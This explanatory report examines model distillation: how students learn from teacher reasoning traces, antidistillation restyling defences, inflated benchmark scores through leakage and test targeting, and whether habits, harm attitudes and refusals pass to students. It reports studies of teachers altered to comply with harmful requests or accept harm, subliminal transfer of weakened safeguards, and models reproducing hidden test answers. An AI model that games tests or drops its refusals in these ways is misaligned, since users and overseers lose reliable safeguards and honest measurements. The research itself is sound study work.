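The three smallest students did worse when trained on long traces than on short solutions, while the largest did almost 14 points better. Llama models followed the same pattern. The disadvantage was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics, so size doesn't fully explain the results. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small general models have too little mathematical knowledge to learn from a strong reasoner.

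The gap is also partly avoidable. Mixing one part long traces with four parts short solutions brought the 3-billion-parameter student to 45.9%, better than either kind alone. DeepSeek's smallest student, which also started from a mathematics model, scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 after training on far more data. In the bottom rows, which matter most for rival laboratories training large models of their own, long traces from strong teachers help a lot.

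The same study compared the students' word predictions before and after training. The words whose ranking changed most were largely stylistic, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". However, the 32-billion-parameter student's score also rose well beyond what it could reach with short solutions, which suggests that more than style had changed. "Wait" is a verbal habit, but it is also often the point at which a model starts to check its work, so counting words can't separate a change in style from a change in reasoning.

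### Changing the style to spoil the lesson

Some researchers attribute much more to style. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Lippmann and Yang trained one student on artificial traces with a uniform layout and another on a stronger model's more complex reasoning. The first student did better, and Lippmann and Yang concluded that distilled models improve largely by copying style. But their "style" includes how a solution is laid out, and some of that is what Li, Cao and colleagues call structure, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest.

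Ngo and Chattopadhyay reasoned that if students learn through the teacher's style, a provider could make its traces less useful to copiers by changing the style while keeping the answers correct. They recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, as it wrote ordinary and restyled answers to the same problems. When they added the average difference between the two sets of recordings to the model's activity, it wrote new answers in the chosen style.

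The four styles were informal thinking aloud without backtracking, reasoning that wandered into an unrelated topic before returning to the problem, reasoning that followed a wrong approach before correcting it, and dense technical jargon.

Mixing the styles evenly hardly changed the teacher's accuracy, but it lowered its students' accuracy. On GSM8K, three students of 3 to 8 billion parameters lost between 9% and a little over 11%. Qwen3-8B, a stronger student, lost 6% to 7% across the two mathematics tests. The wandering style on its own cut one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%, although the teacher scored higher on that test in this style than in any of the others.

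Two of these styles, digressions and deliberate wrong turns, change more than wording. They add steps that don't belong, somewhat like the steps from other problems that lowered scores below the untrained student's in the experiments by Li, Cao and colleagues. Those experiments also suggested that students benefit from seeing mistakes corrected. Deliberate wrong turns hurt anyway, possibly because they teach the student to begin with a mistake without showing how a solver notices one, as a real dead end does.

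Another model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then rewrote the spoiled traces in plain language. It had to keep every calculation and the order of the steps, but could drop irrelevant remarks. This made the traces easy to learn from again. A simpler paraphrasing tool, which mainly swapped words and reordered sentences, didn't help. A copier could therefore undo the defence by running a capable rewriter. The tests used a fairly small teacher and mostly easy problems, so they don't show how well the defence would work for a leading commercial model.

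This result makes it hard to separate style from substance. The changes were mostly stylistic for the teacher, whose answers stayed about as accurate, but they determined how much of the mathematics the students learned. The useful content must already have been in the original text, since the rewriter was able to recover it. So if a student's score changes when the teacher's style does, that doesn't show the student had learned only style. And when a student learns little from a rival's text, the text may still contain a lot that a better-prepared student could learn, or that rewriting could make easier to learn.

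## Whether benchmark gains survive stricter tests

Most evidence about student models' abilities comes from test scores, which can rise without a matching rise in ability. Judges may prefer the new answers for their length and layout, or the answers may have become easier to grade. Test questions may have reached the student through its teacher, and developers can choose training problems that resemble the test. On a short test, a score can also rise by chance.

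### Judges who like long, tidy answers

The Chatbot Arena leaderboard, later called LMArena and now simply Arena, ranks models by votes. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. In 2024 the people running it wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how they estimated the voters' taste for style and separated it from the models' strength. In outline, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

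$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength, $s$ measures the length and formatting of its reply, and $\gamma$ is the effect of those features on votes. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Without the last term, a model that wins votes by writing long replies gets a higher estimate of $\beta$. Adding the term changed the ranking, and Arena found that length mattered much more than formatting.

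This correction may remove some real quality, because longer answers can also be more complete. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which later made a similar correction for emotional tone, acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, avoided the problem by editing the answers. They took the replies of one fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, made one kind of change to all of them, and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

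| Change to every reply | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as far as possible, keeping the facts | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is a little uneven, since sarcasm affects a whole reply and the factual error only part of it. Still, a judge that takes off 13% when every answer contains an important error is a poor guide to accuracy. Feuer and colleagues also asked four judge models to mark separate qualities. Across the models they judged, the mark for style had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. (A judge that likes an answer may mark it up on everything, so these figures can't prove that style came first.)

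The Berkeley group found in 2023 that a student model copies length and layout fastest, so a high score from a judge that favors those features may reflect only the teacher's style.

### Answers that are easier to mark

Tests with a single right answer don't need a judge, but a program still has to find the answer in the reply. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, encountered this problem with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its testers used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests that told the model to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then its confidence. Without the prompt, the same model scored 5–10% lower.

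The choice of testing program can also affect scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested two distilled students with two common testing programs, using the same questions, settings and hardware. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 26.6% on AIME 2024 in both. A 7-billion-parameter student from the s1 project, trained on R1's traces, scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, so the gap between the students was twice as large in the second. Each score is an average of only three runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

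Such effects usually favour distillation, because the untrained model is the one that tends to answer in an untidy way.

### Test questions that arrive through the teacher

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for exact copies. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that this isn't enough, because paraphrases, fragments of solutions and samples distilled from other models can still point to the right answers.

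In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model on GPQA science questions, including those they later used as a test. They then trained small student models on text the teacher wrote that was unrelated to science, either lists of numbers or replies to general instructions. The average score of four students rose from 26.3% to 29.4% after training on the number lists and to 31.1% after training on the replies.

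For one student, Qwen3-0.6B, they repeated the procedure with a clean teacher that had never trained on the test.

| Training text | Test | Before | Clean teacher | Teacher trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | GPQA Diamond | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| Ordinary replies | GPQA Diamond | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| Number lists | ARC-Challenge | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary replies | ARC-Challenge | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

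On GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the teacher's special training added three right answers through the number lists and ten through the ordinary replies. The three could easily be luck, and even the ten are only suggestive when guessing would score 25%. The differences on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, are about four times the standard error. But the ARC teacher was trained only on practice questions, so what transferred was skill at that kind of test, not leaked answers. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that preparation for a test can transfer through unrelated text, and weaker evidence that memorised answers can.

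Direct leaks can do far more damage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for them by giving four open base models some solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same tests with their official answers, including a spelling mistake in the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K in this way.

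When the researchers gave no credit for any question a model had reproduced, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, dropping it from first to last of the four models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash base model lost only 1.5 points. The rule is harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised, but it also misses any leaked question the model didn't write out.

Test leakage can make distillation look better or worse than it is. It inflates the gain when the student picks up test answers that its base model lacked. If the base model has already memorised the test, its starting score is too high and the student seems to learn little. If only the teacher has memorised it, the gap between teacher and base model looks wider than it is, and the student seems to close less of it.

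Tests of agents can leak as well. Terminal-Bench sets tasks at a computer's command line and marks them with hidden tests. On nine of 63 tasks, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules found only in the hidden tests, compared with one for the older Kimi K3. In one case, researchers asked it to list its instructions for harmonising a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and it gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are textbook knowledge, so that example is weaker evidence than it seems. The counts also depend on another model, which identified the suspect statements. *Benchleaking* doesn't trace where the rules came from. They could have come from the test files or from another model's records of the same tasks.

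### Short exams and lucky runs

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on three mathematics tests. The standard deviation between runs of the same model ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, and scores on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, were among the most variable. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points.

If a model has a true success rate of $p$ and takes an exam of $n$ questions once, the standard error of its score is

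$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At $p$ = 30% and $n$ = 30, the standard error is 8.4 percentage points. It includes random variation from both the model's attempts and the examiners' choice of questions. Averaging ten runs of the exam reduces only the first, because the 30 questions stay the same.

The Open-RS models show how noise can inflate a published result. Their developers applied RL to DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student and reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and other tests. Averaged over ten runs, the three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original student. DeepScaleR, another RL-trained version of the student, improved clearly, to 37.0%.

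DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored more than 31 points higher than its base model in the same tests, well beyond this kind of noise. So although noise is a serious problem when comparing two teachers or two training recipes, it matters much less when asking whether traces raise scores at all.

### Training data chosen to resemble the test

A developer can raise a benchmark score without using leaked test questions by collecting training problems that resemble the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested OpenThinker and its successor, OpenThinker2, on six sets of mathematics problems. Both models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on written reasoning.

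| Test | Before | OpenThinker | OpenThinker2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3% | 30.5% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.8% | 71.4% | 87.0% |
| MATH-500 | 77.1% | 88.3% | 81.6% |
| Minerva | 34.9% | 37.9% | 33.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7% | 55.6% | 46.9% |

The newer model is far better on the three contest exams but worse on everything else, and on Minerva it scored slightly below the model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that it did worse on tests missing from its developers' announcement, and they attribute this to the choice of training data. Memorising the 2024 questions can't fully explain its gains, because it also improved on the 2025 exam. It probably did become better at contest exams, but anyone who read only those scores would have overestimated its improvement in mathematics.

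Distillation makes this kind of targeting easy, since a strong teacher model can generate solutions to thousands of test-like problems. But companies also target benchmarks without distillation. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and he calls mild versions of this the industry standard.

MaxxBench, a coding test, measures the effect by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks, for example by asking for lowercase filenames, and updating the marking to match. When *Benchleaking* repeated the test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The scores may have fallen partly because some of the altered tasks are harder. The repeat covered only these two models, so it can't show whether models suspected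 of copying fall further than others.

### Students on a newer exam

The simplest way to guard against memorisation is to test models on new questions. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, after DeepSeek had released its student models. The table shows each model's percentage-point gain over its starting model on the 2024 and 2025 exams, based on results from Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Model | How it was trained | Gain, AIME 2024 | Gain, AIME 2025 |
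|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek student, 1.5B | R1's traces | 17.4 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek student, 7B | R1's traces | 31.6 | 30.3 |
| OpenThinker, 7B | R1's traces | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| s1.1, 7B | R1's traces | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Oat-Zero, 7B | RL | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| LIMR, 7B | RL | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Open Reasoner Zero, 7B | RL | 16.4 | 15.7 |

All the distilled students kept their gains, while two of the three RL-trained models lost theirs. This is strong evidence that the students had not mostly memorised answers. In an earlier comparison, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student also did well on AIME 2026.

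The comparison favors the distilled students in two ways. The testers let them write up to 32,768 tokens but allowed only 4,096 for models built on Qwen's mathematics series, including Oat-Zero, LIMR and the base models of DeepSeek's two students. The newer exam is also the same kind of contest, so results on it can't establish that the students reason better in general.

### Government and private tests

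Evaluations of the models that rival laboratories sell cover more kinds of task. CAISI (2026) chose the tests for its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. They included PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and a restricted set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The table adds figures from CAISI's later evaluation of GLM-5.2.

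| Test | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | Public | 74% | 75% | 79% | 87% | 81% |
| PortBench (coding) | Private | 44% | 42% | 60% | 61% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (puzzles) | Restricted | 46% | – | 63% | – | 79% |

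According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It matches Opus 4.6 on public mathematics and science tests but scores 16 points lower on PortBench and 17 points lower on the puzzles.

To combine the tests, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability $\theta_i$ and each question a difficulty $\delta_j$, and finds the values that best fit the results under the rule

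$$P(\text{model } i \text{ solves question } j) = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j)$$

On the scale CAISI reports, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so on a question V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four.

The difference between public and private scores isn't enough to show that the public scores are inflated and that the private ones measure what copying transfers. A test on which every model scores over 90% can't show much of a gap, and PortBench requires long work with tools, which mathematics exams don't. Comparing odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) on the two coding tests partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench, as would be expected if GLM-5.2's public score were inflated. But Opus 4.8's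 odds are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Opus 4.8 also beats GPT-5.5 on the public test and trails it by 17 points on the private one. A large difference between public and private coding scores therefore isn't limited to Chinese models or to models suspected of distillation.

Other tests of open models had results similar to CAISI's. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. It attributes this to some mix of badly filtered data and training to the test. It also warns that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and these companies sometimes run open models badly. CAISI, however, ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on servers it controlled and checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

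Moonshot's Kimi models are similarly uneven. Kimi K2 Thinking was closer to the leading models in mathematics than in long coding tasks. In late 2025, CAISI measured it at 93.1% on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, just above GPT-5's 91.8%. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56.2%, against 63.0% for GPT-5 and 66.7% for Opus 4. Both tests were public, so the difference can't be due to one of them being kept secret.

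Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot chose, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Joint tests by two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), found it well behind the most capable American models in cyber-attacks. It completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while those models averaged 28.5. They may be much stronger than Opus 4.8, so the two results don't contradict each other.

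*LoLBench* (2026) offers a more direct comparison on 100 new coding tasks, each starting from a long proposal to change a large piece of software. Opus 5 completed 14 tasks and Kimi K3 completed 4. Opus 5 passed 52.7% of the individual checks that the tasks were meant to fix, and Kimi K3 passed 32.5%. Both models worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, which may suit Opus 5 better.

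Some stricter tests do not show a large gap. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on its narrower cyber tasks and reported that open models had moved closer to the leaders since 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and notes that the gap looks steady, not growing, on an independent index.

All these evaluations test finished products. DeepSeek and Moonshot pretrain their own models and run their own RL, so nobody can tell from the scores how much of the models' performance came from a rival's outputs. Weak results on private tests could mean that copying brought narrow gains, but a shortage of computing power could also produce them. Lambert offers a third explanation in Interconnects, that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes them look closer to the leaders than they are.

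### Dividing up a gain

Controlled experiments can separate these causes. In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 40 on a test, the teacher 80 and the student 60, so the student has closed half the gap between the base model and the teacher.

A second student, the control, starts from the same base model. It trains on text that covers the same problems in the same format but was produced without the teacher, such as the base model's own correct solutions. If the control scores 50, then 10 of the first student's 20 extra points could have been gained without the teacher. The other 10 points are 25% of the gap.

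On a held-out test, the base model again scores 40 and the teacher 80, but the student scores 48. The student has closed 8 points of the 40-point gap, or 20%, and some of that gain may also come from format. If half of the gain comes from format here too, the control scores 44 and the teacher contributes 4 points.

| Comparison | Points | Share of the 40-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Student minus base, original test | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50% |
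| Student minus control, original test | 60 − 50 = 10 | 25% |
| Student minus base, held-out test | 48 − 40 = 8 | 20% |
| Student minus control, held-out test, if the control scores 44 | 48 − 44 = 4 | 10% |

The last row depends on an assumed control score. It could range from 0%, if the control also scores 48, to 20%, if the control scores no better than the base. The points lost between the two tests may still reflect a real but narrow skill that the held-out test doesn't require.

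A difference of 4 points is also hard to detect. If the two students' mistakes were independent, a test would need about 1,200 questions for the gap to just reach the usual standard of statistical significance, so a 30-question exam is far too short to detect it.

Published experiments suggest that the share of a benchmark gain due to format varies enormously. The result Vergara-Browne and colleagues got with a tiny program on GSM8K suggests that a control student might achieve nearly the whole gain there, whereas the model that Kim and colleagues trained on its own correct solutions hardly improved. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student lost only 1.3 of 31.6 points on a newer exam, but that exam was much closer to its training than a good held-out test should be.

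### An experiment that would measure transfer

A proper study would first check that a base model can't reproduce the test from memory, then train several copies of it on the same problems and a similar number of tokens. One copy would train on the rival's solutions, another on solutions from a freely available model such as R1, and a control on the base model's own solutions.

The researchers would then test every student model on kinds of questions absent from the training data, with answers a program can check. They would repeat the training as well as the testing, since two students trained on the same data can differ by chance. Finally, each student would get the same amount of reinforcement learning. If the students then performed equally well, the rival's text would have saved time and computing without raising the limit on what the model could do.

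*Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* comes close on two of these points. It compares training on a model's own solutions with training on a stronger model's traces, then applies RL to both versions. Javaheri and colleagues also matched the questions and added RL after distillation, but only on small models. Yang and colleagues matched the problems across many teachers, but only in mathematics and without a no-teacher control.

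Among these researchers, Hochlehnert and colleagues handled repeated testing and newer questions best, although the models they compared were trained on different data. Mansurov and colleagues had the neatest control, a clean teacher, but they used it on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

None of these experiments used a leading closed model as the teacher. The companies that own such models are best placed to run the full study, because they can compare students trained on complete reasoning traces, on summaries and on final replies. Anthropic has already trained students on Claude's outputs, and could settle much of the dispute by publishing those students' scores with a control's.

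## Which habits and safeguards pass to the student

A student model can also pick up habits that tests of correct answers don't detect. For example, two customer-service models may both cancel a flight correctly, but only one looks up the reservation first. This habit is neither a capability, since both models finish the job, nor a matter of tone or layout. If students copy habits like this, they may also copy how a teacher weighs risks to people or when it refuses a request.

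### Comparing habits in tool use

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compared 18 models with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Any model that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, so agreement on that step reveals nothing about where a model's habits came from. The researchers therefore counted a tool as mandatory if every model that completed the task used it, and as optional if only some did:

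$$\text{optional}_t = \bigcup_{M} \text{Tools}(M,t) \;\setminus\; \bigcap_{M} \text{Tools}(M,t)$$

$M$ ranges over the models that completed task $t$. The first measure is how often two models made the same choice to use or skip each optional tool. Including mandatory tools would have raised agreement for other companies' models by about 12 points. Two more measures cover the order of actions (such as checking a record after changing it) and how a model reuses one tool's output in later calls. Separately, a language model rated how similar the wording was, from 1 to 5.

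| Compared with Sonnet 4.5 | Optional tools | Order of actions | Reuse of outputs | Average of the three | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 78.6% | 3.05 |
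| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

Of the other companies' models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the closest to Sonnet 4.5, and on two of the three tool measures it was closer than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1. In one task that involved exchanging goods, Kimi and Claude both began by looking the customer up by email, which the task didn't require. GPT-5 searched by name and postcode straight away.

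To check that the measure responds to copying, the researchers fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 of Claude's task records. The model's average similarity to Claude rose from 59% to 72%, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 64% to 59%. About two-thirds of the rise came from the reuse of outputs, where the student also moved closer to R1. The student's agreement with Claude on optional tools rose by only five points. The average can apparently pick out a known teacher, but this is weak evidence that it could identify an unknown one.

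### What a resemblance proves

Yang, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Kimi inherited its habits from Claude, partly because it resembles Claude more than it resembles GPT-5. But every other model they compared with both also resembled Claude more, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi K2 Thinking was 5.8 points closer to Claude than to GPT-5. DeepSeek-R1 was 7.7 points closer, though it came out months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and can't have learned from it. R1 could have learned from an earlier Claude, but GPT-5 may also just have unusual habits.

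Even a proven link between teacher and student wouldn't show how much capability the student had gained. Kimi K2 Thinking had the most Claude-like habits, yet CAISI found it weaker than GPT-5 and the older Opus 4 at software and cyber tasks that require tools. By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled students learned from a known teacher and improved greatly at mathematics, but they complete too few tool tasks for Yang, Zhang and colleagues to compare their habits.

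A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is even weaker evidence. Names do pass from teacher to student. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of political censorship in DeepSeek's models, reproduces a reply in which one of the distilled students introduces itself as DeepSeek-R1. But a model can learn a stock phrase from very few examples, and the web contains many chatbot conversations that a developer might collect without querying the chatbot. The name suggests that the model saw some of a teacher's text, but it doesn't show how much it saw or whether it learned anything useful from it.

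Some Claude-like replies may also have come from Claude itself. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as their own. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. The Moonshot exchanges that Anthropic counted date from May to July 2026, after *When Agents Look the Same* appeared, so there is no sign that forwarding affected its results. But the study reached its models through the companies' own services, so anyone repeating it would have to rule out forwarding.

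### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a kind of transfer they named subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats or another animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. Student models trained only on the numbers it produced sometimes acquired the same favourite animal.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a safety failure can pass this way. They weakened refusals in two chat models of 7 billion parameters by altering the models' internal activity. Each altered model answered harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on the answers. The share of the failure that passed on is

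$$\tau = \frac{S_{\text{altered}} - S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{altered}} - T_{\text{original}}}$$

$T$ is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the teacher complied with, and $S$ is the same for the student. The control student learned from the unaltered teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's compliance rose from 4% to 92%. Its student complied with 60%, compared with 6% for the control, so $\tau$ = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 61%. The Llama student picked up less of its teacher's compliance. It complied with 5% of the requests when its teacher complied with 45%, and with 25% when its teacher complied with 94%.

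Earlier work suggested that subliminal learning may fail when the teacher and student have different base models, and König and colleagues limit their conclusions to students from the teacher's family. If it does fail across base models, subliminal learning would be a small concern for a laboratory that pretrains its own models and then trains them on a rival's outputs.

The effect may be fragile even within a family. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. Cloud's group had used LoRA for their open models. The animal preferences transferred best with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. The preferences also depended on the prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned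 wolves in 98% of its replies with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. König's students also used a form of LoRA, so their ratios may not apply to a laboratory that trains all the weights.

### Attitudes to harm

In a setup much closer to ordinary copying, *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether a teacher's attitude to safety passes to students from other model families through correct answers to ordinary questions.

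Researchers trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, with opposite endings for each version. In one scenario, where a change carries a 2% chance of injury, the harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until someone had removed the risk, and the harm-accepting version learned to go ahead. The two remained about equally good at academic questions and at refusing plainly harmful requests. On ManagerBench, where a model must choose between an operational goal and protecting people from a stated risk, the harm-avoiding version avoided harm in 56% of scenarios and the harm-accepting version in 25%.

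Both versions and the original then answered thousands of science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers to questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, so that every student trained on the same questions. The students were models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives their scores on new questions from the subjects they had trained on, and how often they avoided harm on ManagerBench.

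| Student | Measure | Untrained | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct answers | 36.5% | 54.8% | 57.9% | 56.0% |
| | Avoided harm | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | Correct answers | 38.6% | 46.9% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| | Avoided harm | 14.0% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Correct answers | 60.2% | 62.3% | 64.1% | 64.2% |
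| | Avoided harm | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The teacher's attitude made little difference to what the students could do, but it changed what they chose by 15 to 28 points. Capability and attitude also moved separately. Granite hardly improved on the questions, yet its choices shifted about as much as Qwen's. (Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often than before training even when they learned from the harm-accepting teacher, so the effect is clearest between students of different teachers.)

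The two teachers would have chosen a different next token at only about 2% of positions in their answers, often on ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When Tang and Yen left those positions out of the training loss, the gap between the two Granite students shrank from 23.5 points to 9.5, and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions didn't shrink the gap, and having another model paraphrase the answers didn't remove it. Later supervised fine-tuning on safety data backfired, reducing the share of scenarios in which the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen student avoided harm from 31.0% to 3.5%. Training the students to prefer the better of two answers made them more careful, but the harm-accepting teacher's students still avoided harm less often than the original teacher's after the same training. A student trained only on correct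 answers, or on rewritten ones, may therefore still take on some of the teacher's attitudes.

But the result depends on the teacher. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with teachers built from a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and the two Granite students differed by less than half a point. All their students used LoRA, so the question Nief and colleagues raised about subliminal learning also applies here. The teachers were also built to disagree, and nobody has published a comparable measurement for a commercial model such as Claude.

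The same worry applies to actions. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher trained to delete files and accounts unnecessarily, and students trained only on its records of tasks in which it deleted nothing. Tang and Yen cite that work as showing that such a tendency can pass from one model family to another.

### Whether safeguards transfer

In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that models built by illicit distillation were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copied. By September it was writing that the safeguards "do not transfer". Safeguards include the refusals a model learns in training and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and replies. The claim is much stronger for classifiers than for refusals.

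Developers who train a model on a rival's outputs can keep the rival's refusals in the training data or remove them. *R1dacted* collected 10,030 prompts on which DeepSeek's R1 refused to answer or gave a stock pro-government reply. R1's six distilled students did the same on between 0.15% and 0.30% of these prompts, so they had picked up almost none of this behaviour along with the mathematics. The researchers then trained a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's evasive answers about Taiwan. It evaded 95.5% of 200 other questions about Taiwan, and its mathematics and science scores were about the same as without the added answers. These refusals were political, but a student learns safety refusals from examples in the same way.

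The copier can also choose which refusals to teach. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write answers that steered around politically sensitive subjects, probably to train its own models to do the same. *SafeSteer* (2026) used distillation to make models safer. Its teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but the students learned the teacher's safety behaviour without its excessive caution.

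Harmless training text can also weaken refusals that the student already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small models from larger ones in the same families, all of them already trained to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama student's compliance rose from 12% to 40%, and the Qwen student's from 18% to 31%. The teacher probably didn't cause Qwen's increase, because plain fine-tuning on the dataset's own answers raised its compliance to 32%. The format of the training text mattered more. When the researchers removed the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, Qwen's compliance stayed at 18%, though Llama's still rose to 30%.

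Distillation doesn't always weaken refusals. In Tang and Yen's experiment, training on science answers from the original Qwen3-32B raised the Qwen student's compliance with harmful requests on another test, SORRY-Bench, from 34% to 49%, but lowered Ministral's from 68% to 58% and Granite's from 33% to 25%. It is therefore fairer to say that students are unlikely to retain refusals than that refusals do not transfer, and a developer that wants them can easily put them back.

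A classifier runs outside the model, so a student cannot learn it from the model's replies. When UK AISI and CAISI compared American models with Moonshot's Kimi K3, they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure what the models themselves could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out simulated attacks. That fits Anthropic's warning, but it isn't evidence that copying caused the problem, because any developer that doesn't build effective safeguards will release an unprotected model, whether or not it copied anything.

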